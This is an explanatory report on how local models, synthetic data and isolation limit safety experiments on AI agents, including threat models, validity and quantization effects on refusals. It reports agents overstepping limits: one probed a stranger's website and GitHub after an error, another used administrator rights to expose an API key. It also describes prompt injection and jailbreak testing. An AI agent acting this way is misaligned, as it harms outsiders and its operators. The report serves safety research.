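# Local Models and Synthetic Data as Limits on Safety Experiments with AI Agents

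## What the boundary consists of

Safety experiments on AI agents test what a language model does when it can act on a computer. A researcher might check whether the model obeys an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email, or whether it approves a payment that company policy forbids. In many of these experiments, the researcher picks a model small enough to run on their own hardware, invents the people and records it will handle, and cuts the test machines off from the internet, mostly so that a test of harmful behaviour harms nobody outside it. Results from a small model working among fictional employees may not hold for an agent in *production deployment*, meaning one in actual use, with real users, data, services and safeguards. How far they hold depends on what the researcher restricted.

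### An agent and its harness

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account, over several steps. For example, an agent might file expense claims for a company's employees. An employee forwards a hotel receipt for 240 euros. The model receives the message and a list of available tools, and outputs a request to open the attachment. Other software opens the file and returns its text. The model then outputs requests to look up the employee in the staff directory, read the travel policy, create a claim in the finance system and, finally, reply to the employee.

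At every step the model produces only text. The *harness*, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits, turns that text into actions and ends the run when it reaches a limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "harness" and "scaffold" to mean the same thing. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the software that makes the agent run and "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and format that the model works from. The broad sense of "harness", which covers all of these, is more useful for safety work because a change to any of them can change what the agent does. For example, if the harness discards the oldest messages once the conversation grows too long, the travel policy may be gone by the time the model decides about the claim.

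Testing an agent therefore means testing the harness and the model together, as Anthropic points out in its guide. The guide also distinguishes the agent's messages from the state it leaves behind. A reply confirming the expense claim is poor evidence that the claim exists, so a sound test checks the finance system's database.

### The threat model

To test whether the assistant is "safe", researchers must first decide what could go wrong and who might cause it. A *threat model* is a statement of what the defender wants to protect (the assets), from whom (the adversary), what that adversary can do, and what the analysis leaves out (the exclusions).

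Network engineers have long limited the threats they design against. Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *RFC 3552 additions*, quote the older guidance for designers of internet protocols, which is to assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the communications channel but that the computers at either end are sound. The guidance deliberately excludes attacks in which one of those computers is compromised. In *The Internet Threat Model*, a section of his textbook on the SSL and TLS protocols, Eric Rescorla warns that designers who don't exclude some threats typically reach deadlock because they try to counter every possible one.

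*ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents with access to files and email, uses a threat model of this kind. The attacker can place hostile content in exactly one channel that the agent is allowed to read, but cannot change the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness gives the model), the model's weights or the software that runs it.

For the expense assistant, the assets are the company's money, the employees' bank details and the assistant's own login to the finance system. The adversary is an outsider who knows an employee's address, can send mail and can read whatever the assistant sends back. That mail can include a false invoice containing instructions for the model to follow, a technique known as *prompt injection*. The exclusions might be a dishonest administrator of the finance system and malware on the company's servers.

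Different adversaries require different tests. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) sort adversaries into seven access classes, ranging from an author who plants text in a document, through people who share the computer, to malware with limited privileges. They add that a result for one class implies nothing about a stronger one. For example, an assistant that ignores malicious text in invoices may still expose its stored notes to a colleague who uses the same computer.

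The agent can also be the adversary. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) studied whether planting fake credentials as bait helps stop an agent that tries to steal records from a web service. In its threat model, the agent can read whatever the service returns and try every key or password it finds, but it cannot run code on the target machine, connect to the internet or tamper with the sensor that detects intruders.

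### Where the model runs, what it handles, what it can reach

The boundary around an experiment has three components: where the model runs, whose data and identities it handles, and what its tools can reach.

*Local inference* means running the model on hardware the researcher controls. The alternative is to send each prompt to a provider such as OpenAI or Google, whose filters, monitors and account controls then apply. Local inference requires an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, unless the researcher is the model's developer. Ghifiardi used models of 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters on Ollama, a program that runs models on one's own machine.

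Tests usually replace a real company's staff with a *synthetic identity system*, a directory of invented people, accounts, permissions and credentials. The expense assistant would find fictional employees there, each with a manager, an approval limit and a password that works only inside the test. The permissions matter as much as the names. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a benchmark for agents that do office work, includes a task in which a supervisor requests approval of a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice in the company's records lowers it to 50,000. In one version the notice is already in force, and in the other it takes effect later, so the same request calls for different decisions.

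Isolation limits what an agent's tools can reach. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), classifies isolation by tooling, host and network. For the expense assistant, tooling isolation determines whether it can run arbitrary code or only read mail and file claims. Host isolation keeps any code it runs from escaping to the host computer. Network isolation determines whether a message it sends can leave the test.

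A researcher can set each component independently. Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, separates the model from the *sandbox*, the isolated environment where the model's commands take effect. A model on a provider's servers can therefore operate machines that have no internet connection of their own. All the combinations below exist.

| Setting | Where the model runs | Data and identities | Reach of the tools |
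|---|---|---|---|
| Ghifiardi, single-agent tests | Researcher's machine | Invented records and credentials | One address inside the lab |
| Ghifiardi, multi-agent tests | Researcher's machine | Invented records and credentials | A rented cloud server, through an authenticated tunnel |
| Zhao and Lin | Providers' servers, for models such as GPT 6 Astra | An invented company | Five to seven containers without internet access |
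| On-device assistant of the kind Chung and Badhe audit | User's own device | The user's real mail, calendar and drafts | Real apps and real recipients |

The on-device assistant and Ghifiardi's agents both use local inference but have little else in common, so a reader learns very little about an experiment from the word "local" alone. Experiments also differ in degree within each column. Zhao and Lin compare 18 environments for agent safety tests, including their own. AgentDojo is at one end, with a mailbox, calendar and bank that are objects in a Python program. LivePI, near the other end, gives a real agent live mail, chat, web and wallet services that the testers control. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) pairs the commercial coding agents Codex CLI and Claude Code with fake credentials and offline containers.

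Closing one component of the boundary does not close another. When AISI blocked an agent's external network access except for routes to model providers, the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the operator's full name from information in its environment.

### Containment, claims and privacy

When a researcher describes an experiment as "local and synthetic", it is easy to confuse two limits. The *containment boundary* limits what the experiment may access or affect. The *claim boundary* limits the systems and conditions to which the researcher applies the results.

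*APEX-Harm* (2026), a benchmark of agents in shared professional workspaces, describes a containment boundary in its ethics statement. The experiments run in simulated workspaces with synthetic credentials and one-time passwords, and they involve no real client information or live external targets. These limits show that no client was harmed, but even stricter isolation could not show which other agents would fail in the same way.

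*Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests whether one agent's credentials or tools can end up with another agent, and it sets both a containment boundary and a claim boundary. The containment boundary is that the researchers contacted no third-party deployment, account or production data. They also replaced the language models with scripts so that data would flow the same way each time. They set the claim boundary by stating that the scripts' behaviour does not measure how reliably the attack works against a production model.

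The design of the comparison determines the claim boundary. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the gap supports a claim about the models in that harness. If each ran in a harness tuned for it, the gap supports a claim about the two complete systems, but not about the models alone. They compare the shared harness to a wind tunnel, where engineers can measure a wing soundly under the airflow they chose, but with no guarantee about other conditions. For the expense assistant, the chosen conditions include the invented staff directory and the absence of a provider's filters.

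Makers of phones and laptops also use local inference to reassure customers about privacy. This promise concerns the user's own data, whereas containment protects people outside an experiment and a claim boundary guards against misreading its results. Chung and Badhe argue that local inference determines only where computation occurs, not who assembles the information the model sees, what the system stores afterwards or what its actions disclose. An expense assistant that runs entirely on an employee's phone could still copy a medical appointment from the calendar into a claim that the finance department reads. A researcher who reports local inference has therefore established neither privacy in this wider sense nor containment, since a local model with a live email account can send messages to anyone.

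### A contained experiment with a tempting claim

David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, show how far one limit can apply without the other. They asked whether safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, also hampers agents at authorised security work. They wrote 30 small tasks around known software defects and ran them in local sandboxes, with the network off unless a task needed a fixed local copy of some resource. They compared official open-weight models with versions that third parties had altered to refuse less.

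With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the altered model succeeded in 14.0% of runs and the official one in 0.7%. With a second Gemma model, the rates were 10.7% and 0.0%. David and Gervais recorded no unsafe actions in the 31B runs, a category that includes any attempt to leave the sandbox. A researcher who stopped after these results could have reported that safety training severely impairs defensive security agents, even though the experiment was well contained.

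The rest of their data contradicts it. The Gemma gap also appeared on ordinary coding tasks, so it was not specific to security. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B the gap reversed, at 2.0% for the altered model and 5.3% for the official one. The altered version of Llama 3.1 8B could not keep to the format for calling tools. The official Gemma 31B model also showed no visible refusals. David and Gervais note that the makers of the altered models may have changed more than refusal. They conclude only that refusal rates do not by themselves explain how such agents perform, and they recommend that researchers measure the whole system.

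### Four kinds of validity

The Gemma result would have misled in more than one way, and methodologists have a separate name for each. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes four kinds of validity from an established social science framework. Its guidelines concern trials with human participants, but the distinctions also apply to agents. Suppose a researcher adds a warning about instructions in attachments to the expense assistant's system prompt, reruns the test, and counts fewer fraudulent claims.

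*Internal validity* is whether the thing the experimenter varied caused the measured difference. If the researcher also switched to a newer model between the two rounds, the switch may have caused the whole difference, rather than the warning.

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property that the researcher says it measures. An assistant that cannot open PDF files will pay no fraudulent PDF invoices, but its perfect score would reflect incompetence rather than caution. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes a related requirement, content validity, which means that the test covers all the relevant aspects of the property. A test that included hostile invoices but no hostile calendar invitations would fall short of this requirement.

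*External validity* means that the result holds for other models, data, settings and times. The warning might work on a small local model with invented receipts but fail on a larger one that reads real correspondence. Tightly controlling the experiment helps with internal validity but not external validity.

*Statistical validity* means that the runs are numerous enough, and the analysis sound enough, to support the stated effect. Ghifiardi reports that the agent stole the records in all 20 sessions while the service leaked a genuine key, and in none of 20 once the leak was closed. But the 95% confidence interval for zero in 20 still includes a true success rate of up to 16.1%. By the same arithmetic, an expense assistant that paid no fraudulent claims in 20 trials might still pay nearly one in six.

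## Why researchers restrict their experiments

Every limit on an experiment narrows the conclusions its results can support. Researchers accept these limits for ethical, legal, contractual and financial reasons. Some of these reasons lead them to use synthetic data, others to isolate the experiment, and a few to use a local model instead of a *hosted model*, which runs on a provider's servers and is accessed through an application programming interface (API).

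### Harm to people outside the experiment

An agent with internet access can affect people who never agreed to take part in a study. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run in which the researchers asked an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to open a text file on a researcher's website. The file did not exist, and the agent received a simulated "404" error. It wrote a script to guess other addresses on the site and searched the web until a search engine temporarily blocked it. Then it found the researcher's account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and read every text file there. One file contained a well-known AI safety benchmark, including requests for instructions on creating a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account that the agent was using and alerted its billing contact. The university administration and campus security eventually became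 involved.

The task was harmless and nobody had attacked the agent. In the main study, Jha and colleagues simulated errors in 2,000 agent runs and found at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity in 64.9% of them. A harmless task therefore doesn't guarantee that outsiders will be safe.

Most of their precautions concerned what the agents could reach. They copied ten researchers' home pages into the test container to keep the agents off the real sites, and gave the agents an email tool that only simulated sending. They left the rest of the internet open because they could not afford to host a copy of it and did not want to fill GitHub or LinkedIn with fake profiles. Peer reviewers asked for an audit of the outbound connections, which found no unauthorised contact with third parties. The released code turns outbound connections off by default and uses the researchers' own websites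 as targets.

None of these precautions involves a local model. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, also relies on isolation. Its agents work inside virtual machines with simulated email and replicas of phishing sites.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, gives ethical principles for research on computers and networks. It takes respect for persons, beneficence and justice from the ethics of medical and behavioural research, and adds respect for law and public interest. It also asks researchers to consider everyone a study might affect, including people who aren't enrolled in it. A researcher can't list those people in advance when an agent is on the open internet, which is a good reason to run the experiment on a closed network.

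### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people. Under its principle of *data minimisation*, researchers may process only the personal data that their purpose requires. They also need one of six legal bases, such as consent, which must be informed, specific and freely given.

Consent is hard to get for experiments on a real mailbox. An employee might agree to let researchers test the expense assistant on her email, but the people who wrote to her have not agreed. Some of their messages may mention an illness, and the regulation protects health data more strictly. If an invented mailbox would answer the research question equally well, data minimisation is a strong reason not to use the real one. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of agents that recommend products, uses synthetic user data to prevent leaks of real personal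 information, although it still accesses its models through APIs.

A local model solves a narrower problem by keeping the data from a provider. Under the GDPR, a provider that processes personal data on a researcher's behalf needs a contract to do so. In *AgentStealth*, Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rewrite social media posts so that readers could not infer the author's age or location. They wanted it to run on the user's own device because sending the posts to a cloud service would expose the information it was meant to hide. But running the model locally does not settle whether a researcher may collect the posts.

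Researchers sometimes replace real data and hosted models only in part. Jha and colleagues copied the home pages of real scientists and used hosted models, but they removed names and web addresses from the logs and from everything they published.

### Secrets leaving the laboratory

An agent can also expose the researchers' secrets. In another of Jha and colleagues' runs, an agent lacked permission to read a file. It searched the computer, learned from a log that it had administrator rights, and used them to print all of the system's environment settings. The output included the value the user had asked for and the researchers' OpenAI API key, which gives access to their account.

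A simple defence is to keep real credentials out of the agent's reach. Zhao and Lin keep their API credentials on the computer that runs the evaluation, outside the fictional company's systems. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) route model calls through a relay that the evaluation computer manages. They tested every combination of four harnesses and five models in containers connected to the public internet. They reduced the danger by using only credentials, protected values and targets that were synthetic or their own, so an agent could post an invented password online without harming the researchers.

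A local model needs no API key, and its prompts do not go to another company. Keeping prompts private matters when they contain a client's documents or an unpublished attack, but much less when they contain invented invoices.

Publication can also expose secrets. *APEX-Harm* commits to leaving live credentials and external targets out of its public release, because detailed attacks could help someone target deployed agents. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests whether an agent's permission still holds when its action takes effect. The team privately reported the flaws it found to the software's maintainers and kept those reports out of the public files.

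### Terms of use and safe harbours

A safety test can look like misuse to a provider. The blocked OpenAI account is an accidental example, and researchers who deliberately test harmful behaviour face a greater risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, argues that terms of service written to deter misuse can also deter good-faith testing, because researchers worry about losing their accounts or facing legal action.

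A researcher who uses a local model has no account to lose, although some open-weight licences also restrict use. However, the researcher cannot test the provider's actual product this way. A *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish conduct that meets stated conditions, would remove that trade-off. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) called for one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who expose safety flaws.

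Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions if they test under disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly and refrain from taking or misusing sensitive information. Researchers would not have blanket immunity, since they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Even without legislation, developers could publish permissions for testing and promise not to retaliate.

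Security researchers already have some protection of this kind. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI invites outsiders to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws through its bug bounty programme. It is less clear whether an agent's reckless response to a missing file would count as any of these.

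HackerOne (2026), a company that runs such programmes, has published a safe-harbour framework for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. The framework covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If an agent under test reaches someone else's website, the owner of that site has made no such promise, so researchers need to isolate their experiments even when they have a provider's permission.

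### Fixed weights, internals and cost

A provider can change a hosted model or the software around it, and can eventually retire the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and its successor. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments complicate that comparison, but an outside researcher repeating a test would face the same changes, usually without knowing about them.

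Researchers can repeat an experiment on a downloaded model because its weights file stays the same, but the rest of the experiment has to stay fixed too. Ghifiardi named the exact version of his smaller model, recorded the random seeds and froze the protocol before the first measured session. He later edited the gateway that guarded the records, so his results describe an archived version of it. Other researchers also need the test data, and invented records are much easier to publish than a company's mail. *APEX-Harm* records model versions, settings, retries and exclusions, which documents the conditions of a test on a hosted model but doesn't let anyone repeat it after the model is retired.

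Some research requires access to a model's internals. *Activations* are the intermediate values that a model computes as it processes text, and researchers who want to read or change them need more than the text an API normally returns. Retraining a model, as Shao and colleagues did, usually requires its weights. David and Gervais could compare official models with altered ones only because the originals were open-weight. A developer could give outsiders secure access to a closed model's internals, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors, but most researchers do not have such access.

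Cost is a less clear reason to use local models. Jha and colleagues spent about $1,250 generating their runs, with $1,232 going to API charges and under $20 to rented computers. The average run cost between $0.18 and $2.38, depending on the model. Cost limited their test of Anthropic's Claude Code to 80 runs, and they acknowledge that limited resources weakened their evidence on whether more capable models behave worse.

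A local model has no charge per call, but it can be slow. In one of Ghifiardi's multi-agent tests, six agents shared a model on his machine and averaged about five turns in the 180 seconds allowed. The time limit stopped them before there was anything for the defence to act on, so the test showed almost nothing about it.

### What each combination satisfies

The table combines the two choices that researchers most often report together.

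| | Synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | Protects personal data. Puts no provider account or API key at risk. Allows fixed weights, shareable data and access to internals. No charge per call. | Keeps the data from a provider. Puts no provider account or API key at risk. Allows fixed weights and access to internals. No charge per call. Data protection law still applies, and other researchers may be unable to obtain the data. |
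| Hosted model | Protects personal data and allows researchers to share it. The provider's terms, charges and changes to the model still apply. | Satisfies none of the reasons by itself. Researchers must rely on consent, contracts and the removal of identifying details. |

The table omits harm to outsiders because that harm depends on isolation in all four cells. Ghifiardi's study belongs in the first cell, and the anonymiser that Shao and colleagues built for users' devices belongs beside it. Zhou and colleagues used synthetic data with remote models. Jha and colleagues' web tasks, which used real home pages and commercial models, come closest to the last cell.

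The risk of harm to outsiders, the use of personal data, the protection of laboratory secrets and the need to share a reproducible test all call for synthetic data or isolation. Only exact reproduction and access to a model's internals require its weights, while terms of use and cost merely make a local model more convenient. Many teams choose their restrictions to fit these reasons. For example, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* runs commercial agents in offline containers and reports each model's results to its vendor, which would be pointless if the models were only stand-ins for the vendor's product.

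A researcher who uses a small local model for safety may therefore make the experiment less relevant while gaining little protection. The expense assistant could run on a leading hosted model without harming anyone, as long as the employees were fictional and its messages could not leave the test.

### The dilemma of testing on live systems

Williams and colleagues ran into a drawback of isolation when they tried to forecast how an unreleased OpenAI model would behave as a coding agent. Such an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and many of them read or change something outside the conversation, such as a code repository or a network service. Recreating all of these exactly as they were is often infeasible. But letting the new model act on the live systems would defeat the purpose of the test, because it could leak sensitive information or make damaging changes during the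 evaluation.

The same dilemma applies to the expense assistant. A researcher could learn how often it would pay a false claim at a real company by connecting it to the company's finance system, but each failure would cost the company money.

Williams and colleagues sought a compromise between the two by having a second language model simulate the tools. The simulator could consult the original agent's run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. The new model being tested could attempt a destructive command without destroying anything live. Read-only access is still weaker protection than full isolation, because even a lookup request can disclose information to whoever receives it.

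### Unequal access to evidence

This solution depended on records that few others have. The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, for which the company had kept the full state of the code. For the chat experiments, Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Software first removed identifying details, and the published results contain only aggregate figures.

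Privacy also limits developers. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats and business customers' traffic, so their rates best describe the remaining conversations. Outside researchers have access to far less data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that user conversations are private, so AI companies usually cannot share them with academics, safety organisations or one another. Public chat collections are only a partial substitute. Outside researchers also generally cannot see a model's raw reasoning, which would help them judge whether it meant to deceive.

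Outsiders can't easily estimate how often a failure occurs without production logs. The 64.9% that Jha and colleagues report is a rate among runs in which they had caused an error. To estimate how many real sessions go wrong in the same way, outsiders would need to know how often real agents meet such errors and what they do next. The provider is best placed to measure this, but it has a commercial interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues write that developers who let outside assessors see private information can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

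### The case against restriction

Critics of heavy restriction argue that it leaves the systems people use unexamined. Klyman and colleagues warn that without independent research, nobody knows whether deployed AI systems are safe or carry widespread, undiscovered risks. HackerOne, which sells testing services, makes a similar case for testing under real-world conditions.

*Agent Meltdowns* offers the critics some support. When the web address returned a 404 error, agents using one harness, the HAL Generalist Agent, went on to probe the web in 83 of 120 runs. In a container with no network, the first attempts would have failed, and the researchers would not have seen an agent find a stranger's GitHub account and work through its contents.

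The usual reply is that an open test exposes people to a risk they have not accepted, and the trial run that ended with campus security shows that the risk is real. This justifies isolation and synthetic data, but not avoiding commercial models. Researchers can test a deployed product with invented employees or test accounts, and a safe harbour would remove much of the contractual risk of doing so. The critics therefore have good reason to object to the barriers around hosted models, but a weaker case if they want agents to run freely among real people's accounts.

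Researchers with permission to test a product would still not see what happens in ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information, which could let them check a developer's safety claims without publishing users' conversations. They say the most demanding forms of these audits are not yet feasible, so for now companies still hold the best evidence about real use of their own products.

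## How a local copy differs from the original model

A researcher who runs an open-weight model on a laptop rarely tests exactly what the developer published. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies of the model that somebody evaluated. People check whether such a copy is still capable, but they generally assume that its refusals haven't changed. The software and settings used to run the copy can also change its behaviour, even though the model's name stays the same.

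### Choosing a file

Developers often publish several *checkpoints*, or saved sets of weights, under similar names. A base checkpoint only continues text, while an "instruct" checkpoint has had further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Third parties also publish altered versions, such as those with weakened refusals that David and Gervais tested.

A local copy is usually shrunk through *quantization*, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision. If the expense assistant used a model with 31 billion weights at 16 bits each, the weights alone would take up 62 gigabytes. At about 4.5 bits each, they would take up only 17 gigabytes.

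Many researchers download a file that someone else has quantized, and files with the same label can differ. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small quantized models in the GGUF file format could still define rare words. With the popular 4-bit recipe Q4_K_M, every file for a model of a billion weights or more preserved this ability except one, a version of Llama-3.2-1B from the company Unsloth, which lost 5%. Some 2-bit files were unusable but carried no warning. A report on a local experiment should therefore identify the exact file, or *build*, as well as the model.

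### Rounding weights to 4 bits

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. In the simplest method, the software divides the weights into small groups, spaces 16 levels evenly between the lowest and highest weight in each group, and rounds each weight to the nearest level. The table shows this for an invented group of eight weights.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −0.30 | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
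| Stored level (0 to 15) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| Weight after rounding | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Rounding error | 0 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 | 0 |

The weights span 0.75, so the 15 steps between levels are 0.05 each. The file stores each weight's level number, the lowest value and the step size. In a group of 64 weights, the last two add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" file often uses 4.5 bits per weight.

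With 8 bits there are 256 levels, so the step shrinks to about 0.003 and the largest possible error falls from 0.025 to about 0.0015. An unusually large weight increases the step. If the last weight were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the 4-bit step would double to 0.10, and the other weights would be rounded more coarsely. Smaller groups limit this loss of precision but take up more space.

Other quantization methods produce models of similar size but with different errors. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to help choose the rounded values. Q4_K_M, from the llama.cpp project, uses another scheme, and MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format.

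### Template, runtime and settings

A *chat template* turns a conversation into the single stream of text that a model receives, with markers where each message begins and ends. Templates can also add content. Qwen2.5's template inserts a default system prompt, and Llama's inserts the current date. Kaya held that date constant so that the prompts would not change from day to day.

Rounding a model's weights can make it follow the chat template less reliably. When Kaya gave 200 harmless prompts to an MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B, the model failed to stop at the end of 10.5% of its replies and went on to write the user's next message. In an agent, a poorly written harness could treat that made-up message as an instruction from an employee.

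The *runtime* is the program, such as llama.cpp, MLX or vLLM, that loads the weights and generates text. For agents, it often includes a parser that recognises tool calls in the model's output. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that the coding model Devstral-Small tried to use its tool on 42.0% of problems but made a valid call on only 8.7%, because most of its calls broke the required format. A researcher who counted only valid calls would conclude that the model seldom tried to use the tool.

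Runtimes can also quantize the *KV cache*, the stored intermediate results that save the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for each new word. This may change the model's behaviour even though the weights file is the same. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models on 1,894 prompts and found no bit width that was safe for every model. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%.

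Context length is how much text the model can take into account at once. A model may support hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), but the cache for that many may not fit on a 16-gigabyte graphics card, so the researcher sets a lower limit, and the harness may have to discard old messages sooner. Token limits matter more when the model is severely quantized. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) report in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* that 2-bit models often repeat themselves in loops until they run out of tokens.

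Finally, *sampling settings* control how the runtime picks each token from the model's list of probabilities. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18–28% of the prompts, a model refused under some combinations and complied under others. Quantization also changes the probabilities, so the same temperature can produce a different amount of randomness in the copy than in the original (*TempQuant*, 2026).

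### Three small models at 4 bits

Kaya isolated the effect of rounding by giving each rounded build and its 16-bit original the same prompts. The study covered Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya set the temperature to zero and wrote down the main tests and decision rules in advance. The originals produced identical text when run again on 100 prompts, so randomness in the software did not explain any differences between the builds and the originals.

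The researcher ran two main tests. In the *prefilled test*, the researcher supplied the opening of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued it. In the *jailbreak test*, the model wrote its reply from the start, in response to each of 400 prompts designed to keep it from refusing. These prompts were held out, meaning they had not been used to choose what to test. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

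Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% against 9.5%, but it refused plainly worded safe requests about as often as the full-precision model. Kaya concludes that the 4-bit build was no better at recognising harm, despite fulfilling fewer jailbreak prompts, though the comparison on harmless requests was exploratory.

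Qwen2.5-3B shifted in the other direction, and on the other test, which used prefilled requests. The judge classed its replies as continuing into harmful content for 18.0% of these requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. Kaya also labelled a sample of replies by hand and estimated a much larger rise of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. The hand labels differed from the judge's mainly on replies that the 128-token limit had cut off just as the model began to comply. Both sets of labels show a rise, but its size is uncertain.

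Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test. Its 4-bit build had complied 10.0 percentage points more often on an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, but on the held-out prompts the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Without the held-out prompts, the study would have reported an effect that may not exist.

### Changed labels and changed rates

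As a control, Kaya tested 8-bit builds, which predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. In the prefilled test, most of the 8-bit builds' replies still differed from the originals' replies. The judge's label changed for 9.6% of prompts with Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% with Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% with Qwen3-4B. However, the overall rate of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points for any model, which is within the range expected by chance.

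Both results can be true because labels change in both directions. If 28 prompts move from refusal to compliance and 28 move the other way, 56 labels change but the refusal rate stays the same. Many replies in the prefilled test were close to the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny change in the weights can change an early word, and with it the rest of the reply.

The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 139 of the 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 180 for the original. The two differed on 67 prompts, of which only the original complied with 54 and only the 4-bit build complied with 13. If rounding had favored neither compliance nor refusal, those 67 prompts should have split about evenly. Under that assumption, an exact McNemar test puts the probability of a split this uneven below one in a million.

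Suppose the original expense assistant rejects a fraudulent invoice and the local copy pays it. The researcher can't yet conclude that quantization made the copy worse at catching fraud, because there may be as many fraudulent invoices that only the original would have paid.

### Errors of matched size

The 4-bit result has two possible explanations. Refusal might be fragile enough that any disturbance the size of the rounding error pushes a given model in the same direction. Or the effect might depend on the exact rounding error in each weight.

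Kaya distinguished between these explanations by adding artificial errors to the original weights. A *mirror* build reverses the sign of every rounding error, so the weight of −0.17 in the example above would become −0.19 instead of −0.15. Three shuffled builds keep the same errors but assign them to different weights within each group. Three more use random noise of the same overall size. Other builds halve or double the real errors.

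| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled test | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Mirror of the 4-bit errors | 16 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random builds | 16 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the 4-bit errors | 16 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
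| Double the 4-bit errors | 16 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The numbers are changes in compliance from the 16-bit original, in percentage points. On average, the shuffled and random errors barely changed compliance, while the real errors had a larger effect the more Kaya scaled them up. The mirror builds shifted compliance in the opposite direction, although neither result was significant by itself. This pattern favours the second explanation, that the direction of the shift depends on the specific errors.

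The evidence for Llama-3.2-3B is more mixed than the average suggests. Its three shuffled builds became less compliant by 4.8 points on average, about half the real effect, while the three with random noise became more compliant. Six artificial builds give only a rough estimate of the effect an error of this size can have. The study also covers only three small models, at a temperature of zero.

### Why size and quality do not predict refusal

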